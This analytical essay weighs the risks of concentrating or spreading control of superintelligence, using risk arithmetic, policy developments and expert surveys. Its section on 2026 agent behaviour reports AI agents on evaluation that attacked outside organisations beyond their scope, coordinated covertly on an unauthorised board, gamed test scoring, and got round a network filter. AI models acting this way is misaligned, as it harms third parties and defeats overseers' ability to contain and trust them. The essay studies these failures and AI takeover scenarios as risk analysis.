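Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explains why the benefit of shortening a dangerous period depends on the kind of danger. A "state risk" comes from being in a particular condition, and total exposure grows with the time spent there. Asteroids pose a state risk to humanity, because every extra century without a defence brings another chance of an impact. A "step risk" comes from making a transition, and moving faster doesn't reduce it in proportion, just as running through a minefield at twice the speed doesn't halve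 the chance of treading on a mine.

War, theft of the model and coups are mainly state risks, since each could happen in any month while control is contested. Handing real power to a system stronger than its makers is mainly a step risk, because the danger depends on how well the makers prepared.

If a state risk runs at a constant yearly rate r for t years, the chance that it strikes at least once is:

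1 − e^(−rt)

If the yearly rate of catastrophe is r and the transition lasts t years, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−rt), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Suppose a rushed transition has a 3% yearly rate and lasts three years, while a careful one has a 1% yearly rate and lasts fifteen. The chance of catastrophe is 8.6% for the rushed transition and 13.9% for the careful one. The careful transition is more dangerous overall because it lasts five times as long, which outweighs a yearly rate one-third as high. It would have to finish in less than nine years to have the lower total risk.

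For comparison, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity will irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That would equal a yearly rate of about 6%.

Adding a step risk can reverse the result. Suppose the hurried team has a 20% chance of losing control when it hands over power, and the careful team, with twelve more years of research, has a 5% chance. The totals are then:

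rushed: 1 − 0.914 × 0.80 ≈ 27%

careful: 1 − 0.861 × 0.95 ≈ 18%

With these numbers, rushing is better only if the hurried team can keep its step risk below about 10.5%. So people who agree on the yearly chance of war can still disagree about whether to hurry, because they disagree about how much extra research would help.

A delay reduces the step risk only if people use the time to make the transition safer. If two governments raced in secret for twelve years, they would add state risk and might learn little about alignment. The best case for slowing down is therefore for contenders to do it together and spend the time on safety research. Those who favor hurrying can best argue that the period of rivalry is itself dangerous and that nobody would use the extra years well. Any contender can make this argument for hurrying, and if two contenders both believe it, they will race each other.

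Assuming a constant yearly risk is convenient but can mislead badly, because the danger probably comes in bursts. Suppose the risk is 0.5% a year for fourteen years and 10% in the one year when a project automates its research. The total risk is about 16%, but someone who had seen only the first ten years pass quietly couldn't tell whether the danger was low or the project hadn't yet reached the high-risk year.

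Uncertainty about the annual rate matters too, especially over long periods. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the average is 1%, but the chance of catastrophe over a century is 43%, compared with 63% for a steady 1%. Surviving for decades is some evidence that the rate was the lower one. Events can also change the rate. A near miss may frighten governments into cooperating, or convince one of them that it has to finish first.

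Delay can also change who ends up in control. Fifteen years is long enough for several American elections, for a Chinese succession and for other projects to catch up. The formula for T treats the contenders as fixed, so it leaves out this change, which could equally make the outcome better or worse.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The argument for human control assumes that developers can make an AI do what its controller wants. Events in 2026 gave some direct evidence about this assumption. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported the same month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages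 and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. That fits Herd's worry about an AI whose strongest aim is to complete its latest task, and an AI could behave this way without wanting to rule. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly. People made those mistakes, but a system that understood and respected its limits would have been safer despite them.

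One comparison suggests that more capable models don't automatically stay within bounds. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and greater skill may have let Astra finish attacks that Sol would also have attempted.

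OpenAI responded by pausing one kind of training for two weeks and holding back its largest planned training run until late August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September an agent in another training run got round a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

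None of these systems had decisive power, and people noticed the failures and contained them. The incidents still make it harder to assume that an AI will obey when someone tries to take control, so they raise the part of T that comes from AI disobedience. They aren't evidence about how rulers behave, because no ruler ordered the attacks, and the same task would have led to the same problem whether a kind or a cruel person had assigned it. Suppose a reader had put both T and S at 5%, for a total risk of 9.75%. If the incidents persuaded him to raise T to 15% and leave S at 5%, the total would be 19.25%.

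The pauses are mildly encouraging, because a company with strong commercial reasons to continue stopped anyway. But they lasted weeks or had no announced end, and they came after the failures. They don't show what a developer would do if a rival were about to win. Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026 is less encouraging on that point. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

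### Attempts at coordination

By early October 2026, the two leading governments had agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the *Express Tribune*. The reports describe ways of communicating but mention no limit on what either country may build.

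An incident channel between Washington and Beijing could still prevent a war. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that they were probably responsible. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have spent that week deciding how to respond to an apparent American attack. Washington could call to explain that no American had ordered it, but this would help only if Beijing believed the explanation. Patell and Guest describe the same credibility problem for promises.

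Some AI company leaders have asked to slow the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment. Admitting outside evaluators is the easiest of the three measures, however, because a company can do it without falling behind its competitors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and the Associated Press reported at the end of the month that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

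In Armstrong and colleagues' model, agreements help by reducing enmity, merging teams, or getting everyone to take more precautions than they would choose alone. Talks may reduce enmity a little. Putting evaluators in rival companies could help enforce an agreement on precautions, but if the evaluators also tell each company how close its competitors are, that information could increase the risk, as it does in the model.

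On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors could search models for secret loyalties, one of the dangers that Forethought describes. But an executive who had planted such a loyalty would have a strong reason to restrict what the auditors saw, and under a voluntary accord he could do so without breaking any law.

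## Whether spreading control would lower the risk

A 5% risk of a very bad future under one controller is a reason to avoid that arrangement only if an alternative has a lower risk. There are two main alternatives. A small group or an accountable institution could share control of one superintelligence, or many people, companies and states could each have a powerful AI that obeys them. cousin_it prefers the second because he expects rulers to mistreat anyone without power of their own. Herd thinks the second would be more dangerous than having one controller.

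Herd thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, probably make the world safer today. He would prefer broad distribution up to the point where AI threatens humanity's existence, but he objects to distributing AI that can improve itself and invent new weapons.

### Why many AIs might not stay in balance

A rifle gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, so a million rifles in private hands can roughly balance one another. Herd compares AI to "a gun that can turn into a nuke", because an owner could tell the AI to hide, build its own factories underground, and improve itself until it was strong enough to win. In 2024, Herd described the result as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, played only once. They would all be better off if nobody attacked, but the first to attack probably wins, which favours the most vicious.

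He accepted that the nuclear powers have survived a similar standoff, but noted that there are only nine. After discussing the post with commenters, he concluded that a handful of governments with their own superintelligences might survive for a time, but not indefinitely unless the AIs invented new ways to cooperate. One commenter thought more nuclear powers might strengthen deterrence, because an aggressor would face an alliance of everyone else. But a self-improving AI might be able to hide who had attacked, or leave nobody able to retaliate.

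Another commenter noticed a tension in the 2024 post. Herd argued that the first developer of AGI would struggle to stop everyone else from building it, but also that whoever attacked first would win. But if attacking first wins, the first developer could stop the others by attacking. Herd replied that such an attack might be possible but bloody, so decent leaders might put it off until somebody worse acted. By 2026, he had come to expect that good people would overcome their scruples on their AGI's advice. If he is right, a world with many AGI holders might end early, with a single winner.

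Automated armies could make the balance even more fragile. Forethought points out that a cyberattack on an automated army can give the attacker control of it. One success could therefore make the next one easier, whereas destroying a rival's tanks doesn't give the attacker any tanks.

Herd also worries that each additional project is another chance to build an AI that obeys nobody. He concedes that without that danger he would be undecided between concentration and proliferation, so his optimism about secure rulers isn't enough to settle the question.

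### One thousand holders

Suppose that 1,000 people or organisations each hold an AI that could destroy civilisation, and that each has a 0.1% chance of ever using it that way. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a more general version. If E holders each have a yearly chance P of ending civilisation, the chance of civilisation surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E × y), and its median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. If the 0.1% were a yearly chance for each of the thousand holders, civilisation would have an even chance of surviving about eight months.

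Sotos was mainly concerned with engineered germs. As a rough guide to how many people might one day be able to make one, he counted about 180,000 scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years. For a civilization with that many such people to have an even chance of lasting a century, each person's chance of ending it would have to be about one in 26 million per year.

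The 63% depends on several assumptions besides the invented 0.1%. Any holder can act alone, nobody can stop an attack, and one attack is enough. Relaxing the second assumption makes a large difference. The table shows the chance of at least one successful attack when defences independently stop a given share of attempts:

| Holders | No defence | Defences stop 90% | Defences stop 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
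| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% |

It also matters whether the holders' risks are independent, because some facts affect every holder at once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that civilisation-ending weapons are hard to make and a 10% chance that they are easy to make. Each holder's chance of using one is 0.01% if they are hard to make and 0.91% if they are easy. The average is still 0.1% per holder, but the chance of at least one catastrophic use falls to about 19%. Most of that risk comes from the case where the weapons are easy to make, in which catastrophe is almost certain.

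To keep the total risk at 10%, the top of Herd's range for a single ruler, each of the thousand holders would need a chance of about one in 9,500. But a 10% risk from a ruler and a 10% risk from a thousand holders may be risks of different outcomes. Suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction 0, and a cruel ruler's permanent regime −1. A ruler with a 10% chance of being cruel is then worth 0.8 on average, and a thousand holders with a 63% chance of causing extinction are worth 0.37. If the cruel regime is worth −10, the ruler's average falls to −0.1 and the thousand holders look better, even though they are much more likely to cause a disaster.

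### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known general argument for worrying about many holders. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and some grey ones, but never a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that if nuclear bombs had needed only glass, metal and a battery, no ban could have kept the method secret for long, and many cities would have been destroyed.

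His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no global body can reliably settle the most serious disputes between states, and people have a wide range of motives, with some people, the "apocalyptic residual", willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

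The thousand holders are an example of this kind of vulnerability. Bostrom also describes a "safe first strike", in which only powerful states have the weapons and each has a strong incentive to attack first. That danger doesn't require anyone to have apocalyptic motives, and it resembles Herd's worry about a few governments with their own AIs.

Choosing the holders carefully may help less than it seems. In the example, halving everyone's chance of misuse reduces the total from 63% to 39%. Bostrom expects halving the apocalyptic residual to reduce this kind of risk by only perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be. If 1,000 people would use a weapon and one user is enough to end civilisation, stopping 500 of them would not prevent that outcome.

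More reliable prevention would require close surveillance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, an AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers can send a drone or the police. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. Herd expects factories and computing sites to become smaller and easier to hide, so monitoring would have to become more detailed. He points out that such a system would itself concentrate ultimate power, which would defeat the purpose of giving everyone an AI.

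Bostrom shares part of this worry, and he doesn't say whether the benefits of surveillance and global government outweigh the dangers. However, his argument supports only an institution with the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. It wouldn't need to dictate people's religion or run the economy.

Herd's case for concentrating control depends on new weapons being easier to make than to stop. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and if he is right, Herd's case is weaker. Hanson also warns against relying too much on governance.

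### Whether defence can keep up

AI would help defenders as well as attackers. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied what happens when both sides invest more. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), they found that the result varies greatly between technologies, and that missiles probably favour attackers. In the paper's example from biology, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a poison that a weaker model designed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity.

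Computer security offers more hope, because a defender can use many layers. Suppose an attack has to get past ten independent defences and has an even chance at each. About one attack in a thousand gets through. If its chance at each falls to one in four, only about one in a million does, so the defender can face a thousand times as many attacks at the same risk. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds a similar effect for speed, with small changes in the defenders' relative speed corresponding to exponential changes in the number of attacks. Defenders can also slow things down, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions.

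These advantages help only those who use them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the hopeful results assume companies will invest in defence. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that generating possible attacks often takes fewer resources than checking every patch. A hospital running old software could stay exposed for years after an AI had found a flaw in it and written a patch.

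Giving defenders the best models first might help. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) suggests that defenders with privileged access could gain the advantage over attackers if they automated patching, detection and response on a large scale. But then power would no longer be evenly distributed. Herd argues that anyone whose AI was strong enough to protect the world from everyone else's AIs could probably use it to defeat everyone else. cousin_it's worry about unaccountable rulers would then apply to the protector.

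### Whether many AIs could check one another

Besides better locks and vaccines, supporters of distribution can point to monitoring. If most AIs obey people who want to live, those AIs could watch for the few that don't. One commenter on Herd's 2024 post pointed out that all the contenders would have superhuman advice. If fighting would obviously end in disaster and a cooperative alternative existed, their AIs would presumably tell them.

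Good advice may not be enough, though. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told 80,000 Hours that people can all see a war coming and still make it more likely by trying to prevent it. The AIs might also share weaknesses if they were copies of a few models. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so adding agents doesn't necessarily increase resistance.

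The AIs would also need to know what the others were doing. An AI can't stop a weapons factory it doesn't know about, so the AIs would need access to other people's computers, factories and laboratories. There would still be surveillance, but it would be divided among many watchers.

### Dividing authority over one AI

A society can limit a ruler without giving everyone a superintelligence. In an essay cited by *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh connect the control of superintelligence with republican constitutionalism, a tradition that uses law and divided powers to restrain governments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated control nor wider access is automatically safe, because much depends on accountability, limits on institutions and whether people can contest decisions.

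A judge wouldn't need her own AI to stop a president if the president's AI refused to carry out orders she had blocked. An ordinary court depends instead on soldiers and officials to respect its rulings. Developers would have to build the court's authority into the system and make sure the president couldn't remove it.

Requiring agreement can also greatly reduce the risk from many holders. Suppose the thousand holders form 500 pairs, and each pair's AI attacks only if both partners agree. If the partners' wishes are independent, the chance that a given pair agrees to destroy civilisation is 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million. The chance that any of the 500 pairs does so is about 0.05%, compared with 63% when each holder can act alone.

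Real partners wouldn't be fully independent, since one might deceive or threaten the other. If a destructive holder can get his partner's consent one time in a hundred, the total risk is about 1%, still far below 63%. The number of people who can act alone therefore matters much more than the number who share control. A small governing group benefits in the same way, but as with majority voting, it loses much of the benefit if its members are alike or one of them dominates the rest.

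But dividing authority makes it harder to act. If every member can veto a decision, a single member could block the response to a real attack. Courts and legislatures therefore often give leaders emergency powers, which a ruler can misuse. Divided powers also protect only those whom somebody in the system cares about. Nine honest judges could all agree that digital minds have no rights, and legal decisions could then lead to a very bad outcome.

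### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if nobody attacks and every AI obeys its instructions. Rulers who no longer need their subjects have less reason to treat them well, and the paper argues that economies and cultures that no longer need people would also serve them less well. People's votes and purchases would matter less as AI replaced their work.

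The economic part of the argument is that if companies replace workers with AI, most people will lose the wages that let them influence what companies produce. Workers receive about 60% of American economic output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. People might still grow richer through investments or government payments while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to buy food.

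A government could tax those businesses and share the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this moves the problem to the state. A government funded by taxes on AI profits doesn't need its citizens' work, but they depend on its payments. Duvenaud, a co-author, imagines many people becoming full-time activists because political pressure would be their only way to earn more. Governments might respond by making it harder for citizens to apply that pressure.

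Competition makes it difficult to resist handing important decisions to AI. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One keeps people in charge of these decisions and grows by 5% a year, while the other hands them to AI and grows by 15%. After twenty years, the second economy is about six times as large as the first. The first country may then have to copy the second to remain safe, even if nearly everyone in both countries would prefer people to stay in charge.

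This argument from Kulveit and colleagues is strongest against spreading control among many competing holders, since each of them can be perfectly loyal to humanity and still feel forced to give up control. A single ruler has no competitor to keep up with, so he might avoid this danger himself by slowing the economy or leaving decisions to people. But his subjects would still lose the influence they had from being needed.

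An accountable institution falls in between. If it governed the whole world, competition between states wouldn't force it to automate. But its accountability might depend on voters, officials and soldiers whom it no longer needed, and elections could continue long after they stopped affecting important decisions. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a gradual loss of influence followed by a coup or other sudden seizure of power, which could concentrate power that had been widely shared.

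His biggest reason for hope is AIs that are truly loyal to individual citizens, because they could warn people and help them organise. But he expects governments to keep fully obedient AIs for themselves and leave the public with "hobbled civilian versions". Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar AI delegates, along with taxes on AI profits and human oversight of important decisions, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Any country that adopted such measures alone could fall behind, so they too depend on international agreement.

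### What shared control would require

Proposals for shared control differ in how much power they give the shared institution. In 2024, Herd hoped that the first group with AGI would declare a global moratorium on further development, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely enough to win other governments' support. The group would then use its obedient AI to work out how to build one with good values. A commenter on his post distinguished controlling the world forever from being able to stop anyone else from doing so, which might be much easier. An institution limited to the second task would also have less power to abuse.

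For nuclear weapons, Bostrom describes states dismantling their arsenals and accepting inspections as intrusive as necessary, or a global institution keeping some weapons in case anyone cheats. The closest historical attempt was the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of dangerous atomic activities. The Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Governments sharing a superintelligence would also have to settle who must trust the other first.

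They would have to verify at least four things. The first is that no member has a secret project. Inspectors would need to know where large amounts of computing power are and what they are being used for. Suppose each monthly inspection has a 20% chance of finding a hidden project. A project that needs a year to become decisive has about a 7% chance of escaping all twelve inspections, but one that needs only three months has a 51% chance of escaping all three. Both figures would be too low if whatever hides a site from one inspection also hides it from the others, as it might.

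Members would also have to check that the AI they had examined was the one running, and that it had no hidden loyalty. They could compare digital fingerprints to confirm that two copies of a model were identical, but this would not show that either was safe, so each government would want its own experts and tools to examine the model.

Next, the governments sharing control would have to confirm that nobody could give the AI orders without the required approvals. If six governments had to agree but one controlled the data centre, that government might copy the system and remove the approval requirement. They could reduce this risk by splitting the cryptographic keys among themselves and placing the equipment under joint guard. They would also need records of the AI's actions that no member could secretly alter.

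Finally, people outside the governing group would need a way to check that it was keeping to its limits. Herd suggests that publicly verifiable AIs might search encrypted data for forbidden weapons and answer security questions without revealing anyone's private life, though he presents this as a possibility rather than a working design. Even if such AIs could detect a violation, the other members would need enough independent power to stop the violator before it could shut them out.

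## How the figures are produced and how far they can be trusted

There are no past cases of a person controlling a superintelligence, so forecasters can't base their estimates on how often it has turned out badly. Herd relied on his own judgement. Others have divided all possible futures into categories, listed disasters that partly overlap, multiplied probabilities along the branches of a tree, or polled AI researchers. They usually estimated different events, and few of them tried to estimate what happens once a human is in control.

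### Dividing up every possible future

In 2023 Peter Wildeford, who later co-wrote the critique of mutual sabotage, published a "very tentative" forecast of the world at the end of 2100. He split the possibilities into seven categories that don't overlap, so the probabilities add up to 100%:

| The world in 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Broadly like today, with no explosive economic growth and no existential disaster | 73% |
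| A singleton under a rogue AI | 9% |
| Good for humans, but with another moral disaster, such as widespread abuse of digital minds | 6% |
| Aligned AI and a really great future | 5% |
| A singleton under an AI-enabled dictatorship that a human started by misusing AI | 4% |
| Everyone dead from some other cause | 2% |
| Everyone dead because of a rogue AI | 1% |

Anyone who uses this method has to lower one probability to raise another, which makes it hard to rate every danger as likely. But the 4% is only the chance that such a dictatorship exists in 2100. It doesn't measure the chance that the dictatorship is very bad. It also isn't the risk given that a human controls a superintelligence, because nobody controls one in most of the worlds on the list.

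Wildeford's numbers imply only that humans start about 31% of the singletons (4 of 13 percentage points), and even that assumes that no "really great" future has a human ruler. If they all did, the human share would be half (9 of 18 points).

The forecast is now three years old, and the 73% it gives to "broadly like today" may be its most outdated figure. Suppose someone who agreed with the whole list in 2023 now gives that outcome only 50% and scales up everything else in proportion. The chance of a human-started dictatorship rises from 4% to 7.4%, even though its likelihood relative to the other scaled-up outcomes hasn't changed. Wildeford wrote that his views were in flux and that he didn't know how seriously people should take a forecast reaching more than 75 years ahead.

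### Guesses that overlap

Christiano's estimates, also from 2023, do overlap. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets them out:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of the first powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years | 46% |

The 22% for an AI takeover consists of 15% for a takeover by AI built by humans and 7% for a later takeover by AI built by other AI. Of the 20% for mass death, 11 percentage points are for deaths from a takeover and 9 are for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. Adding 22% and 20% would count those 11 points twice, so the total for a takeover, mass death or both is 31%. The remaining 15 points of the 46% are for ruining the future in some other way during rapid technological change. Christiano's examples are "driving ourselves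 crazy", creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments.

A very bad future under one human ruler would mostly belong in those last 15 points, but Christiano doesn't say how many of them it accounts for. He also assumes only that people have built powerful AI, not that anybody controls it.

One commenter doubted that a dictatorship should count as a very bad outcome. Whether rule by a single immortal person is irreversibly bad depends on that person's psychology, and the commenter thought the long-run future would almost certainly be utopian, even if it began with a thousand years under a "Cyber-Caligula". Christiano and the commenter could therefore expect the same events but give different totals.

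Christiano said readers should treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". On different days he might give 33%, 50% or 66% for the same event. He added that only one of the guesses, the 15% for a takeover by AI that humans built, was really related to his work.

His estimates measure different things, so the differences between them are not evidence of a trend. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he expected problems with AI alignment to reduce human potential by 10–20% on average. That is an expected loss, whereas the 46% is a probability. A 22% chance of a takeover that destroyed 90% of human potential would be an expected loss of about 20%, so the two sets of figures are compatible. More recently he has described the risk in words rather than numbers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful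 risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### Multiplying along a tree

A team that entered a 2023 contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried to make its guesswork more systematic by starting with two forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus. Forecasters gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be responsible if a global catastrophe happened. Multiplying these gives about 17%. The team divided this by 65%, its figure for the chance of AGI by 2070, and got a 26% chance of an AGI catastrophe given that AGI arrives by then.

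Next, the team sorted these catastrophes into a tree with sixteen branches, based on how intense the competition was, how fast AI advanced, whether one AI or several dominated, and whether the AI was aligned. For each branch, the team estimated how often people would have lost control and how often humanity would never recover. Of the catastrophes, 22% were permanent and involved a loss of control, and 23% were permanent but didn't involve one. Multiplying each by 26% gives 5.7% and 6.0%, or about 12% in total.

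So about half of the permanent risk comes from AI that people still control. But that half also includes nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely, so it isn't an estimate for a human-controlled singleton. The four branches with one dominant, aligned AI are the closest match. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives 5.4%, 3.6%, 3.2% and 7.0%, so about 19% of all AGI catastrophes, permanent or not, happen in such worlds. Multiplying that share by the 26% chance that AGI leads to a catastrophe gives about a 5% chance that AGI leads to such a world and then to a catastrophe.

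To turn this into the risk given such a world, the team would have had to estimate how common these worlds are:

risk given one aligned AI = 5% / chance of one aligned AI

The risk of catastrophe in such a world is 50% if AGI has a 10% chance of leading to one, but 10% if AGI has a 50% chance. The tree contains only worlds that suffer a catastrophe, so we can't tell from it which risk estimate is right.

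Trees also give a false sense of precision. The team noted that reviewers of another model, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, used the same six steps, but their answers differed by a factor of about a million.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates argues that using a single number for each step in a risk estimate is misleading when people are so unsure about the steps. Bates surveyed 42 people about a version of Carlsmith's model, and multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from AGI that escapes human control. When Bates modelled the uncertainty around each step, the best estimate fell to about 1.6%, and the true risk was more likely than not below 3%.

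A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a disaster requires three independent steps, and each step is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The average for each is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. The eight possible combinations look very different:

| Steps at 90% | Share of combinations | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
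| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

Half the combinations have a risk below 1%, because one unlikely step is enough to make a disaster unlikely. But the average risk is 12.5%, and someone who must decide before learning which combination is real should use the average. Uncertainty alone therefore can't reduce 18.7% to 1.6%, and much of that gap probably comes from how Bates averaged the answers. Bates is more convincing in arguing that research should prioritize finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world over refining the average of the two.

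### Polling AI researchers

The most widely quoted survey figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 9% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

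The same survey also asked more directly for the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 researchers. That mean is nearly twice the mean for "extremely bad" in the first question, although "extremely bad" seems to be the broader category and the first question already assumed that the machines would exist. People probably assign a disaster a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes.

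AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for extinction or similar disempowerment. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the answers varied widely, with a quarter of the researchers saying 1% or less and another quarter saying 25% or more.

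Wording made an even larger difference to the dates. The median researcher gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automated until 2098. AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the two dates are so far apart. People whose answers to similar questions differ by 56 years may not have firm probabilities for much stranger events.

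Non-response is another problem. Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and 51% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if all the researchers who didn't reply would have given less than 10%, to about 95%, if they would all have given at least 10%, though neither extreme is likely. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) thought unconcerned researchers were less likely to take part in the previous survey, which had a 15% response rate. On the other hand, researchers at the leading companies publish less than they used to and are probably under-represented.

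Polling a different group can change the answer much more. Most people attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security work on these risks, and the 59 who answered the organisers' poll gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began. These people chose to attend because they were interested in the subject, so their answers are a poor guide to what researchers in general believe.

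Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would have limited value here, because publishing machine learning papers doesn't give someone expertise on absolute rulers. The question about disempowerment also refers to the human species, so someone who agrees with Bales that a dictator's whims count as human influence could leave human tyranny out of their answer.

AI Impacts asked how much concern authoritarian rulers deserved over the next thirty years, not how likely any outcome was. Portfolio reports that 69–72% of researchers saw cause for substantial or extreme concern in a group of dangers that included authoritarian regimes using AI to control their populations, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. More researchers may therefore worry about rulers than about rogue AI, but they might be thinking of better surveillance in existing dictatorships, which could be nearly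 certain to happen and still fall far short of a singleton.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to giving a probability. It describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that the centralisation of power through AI had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and a market crash could cause a loss that large without changing who governs.

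*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got an answer of about 10%. This matches the human median in the 2024 survey, but the models learned from human writing that probably included many such estimates, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

### The estimates side by side

Current and former employees of AI companies have also given figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives a figure of about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% within three years from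 Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

The table puts these beside the other estimates. "None" in the third column means that the author doesn't assume any particular event happens first.

| Author and date | Event | Condition | Time span | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herd, 2026 | Very bad outcome | One powerful person controls a superintelligence securely | As long as he wants to rule | 1–10% | Personal judgement |
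| Caplan, 2008 | World totalitarian government that lasts at least 1,000 years | None | Begins within 1,000 years | 5% | Guess |
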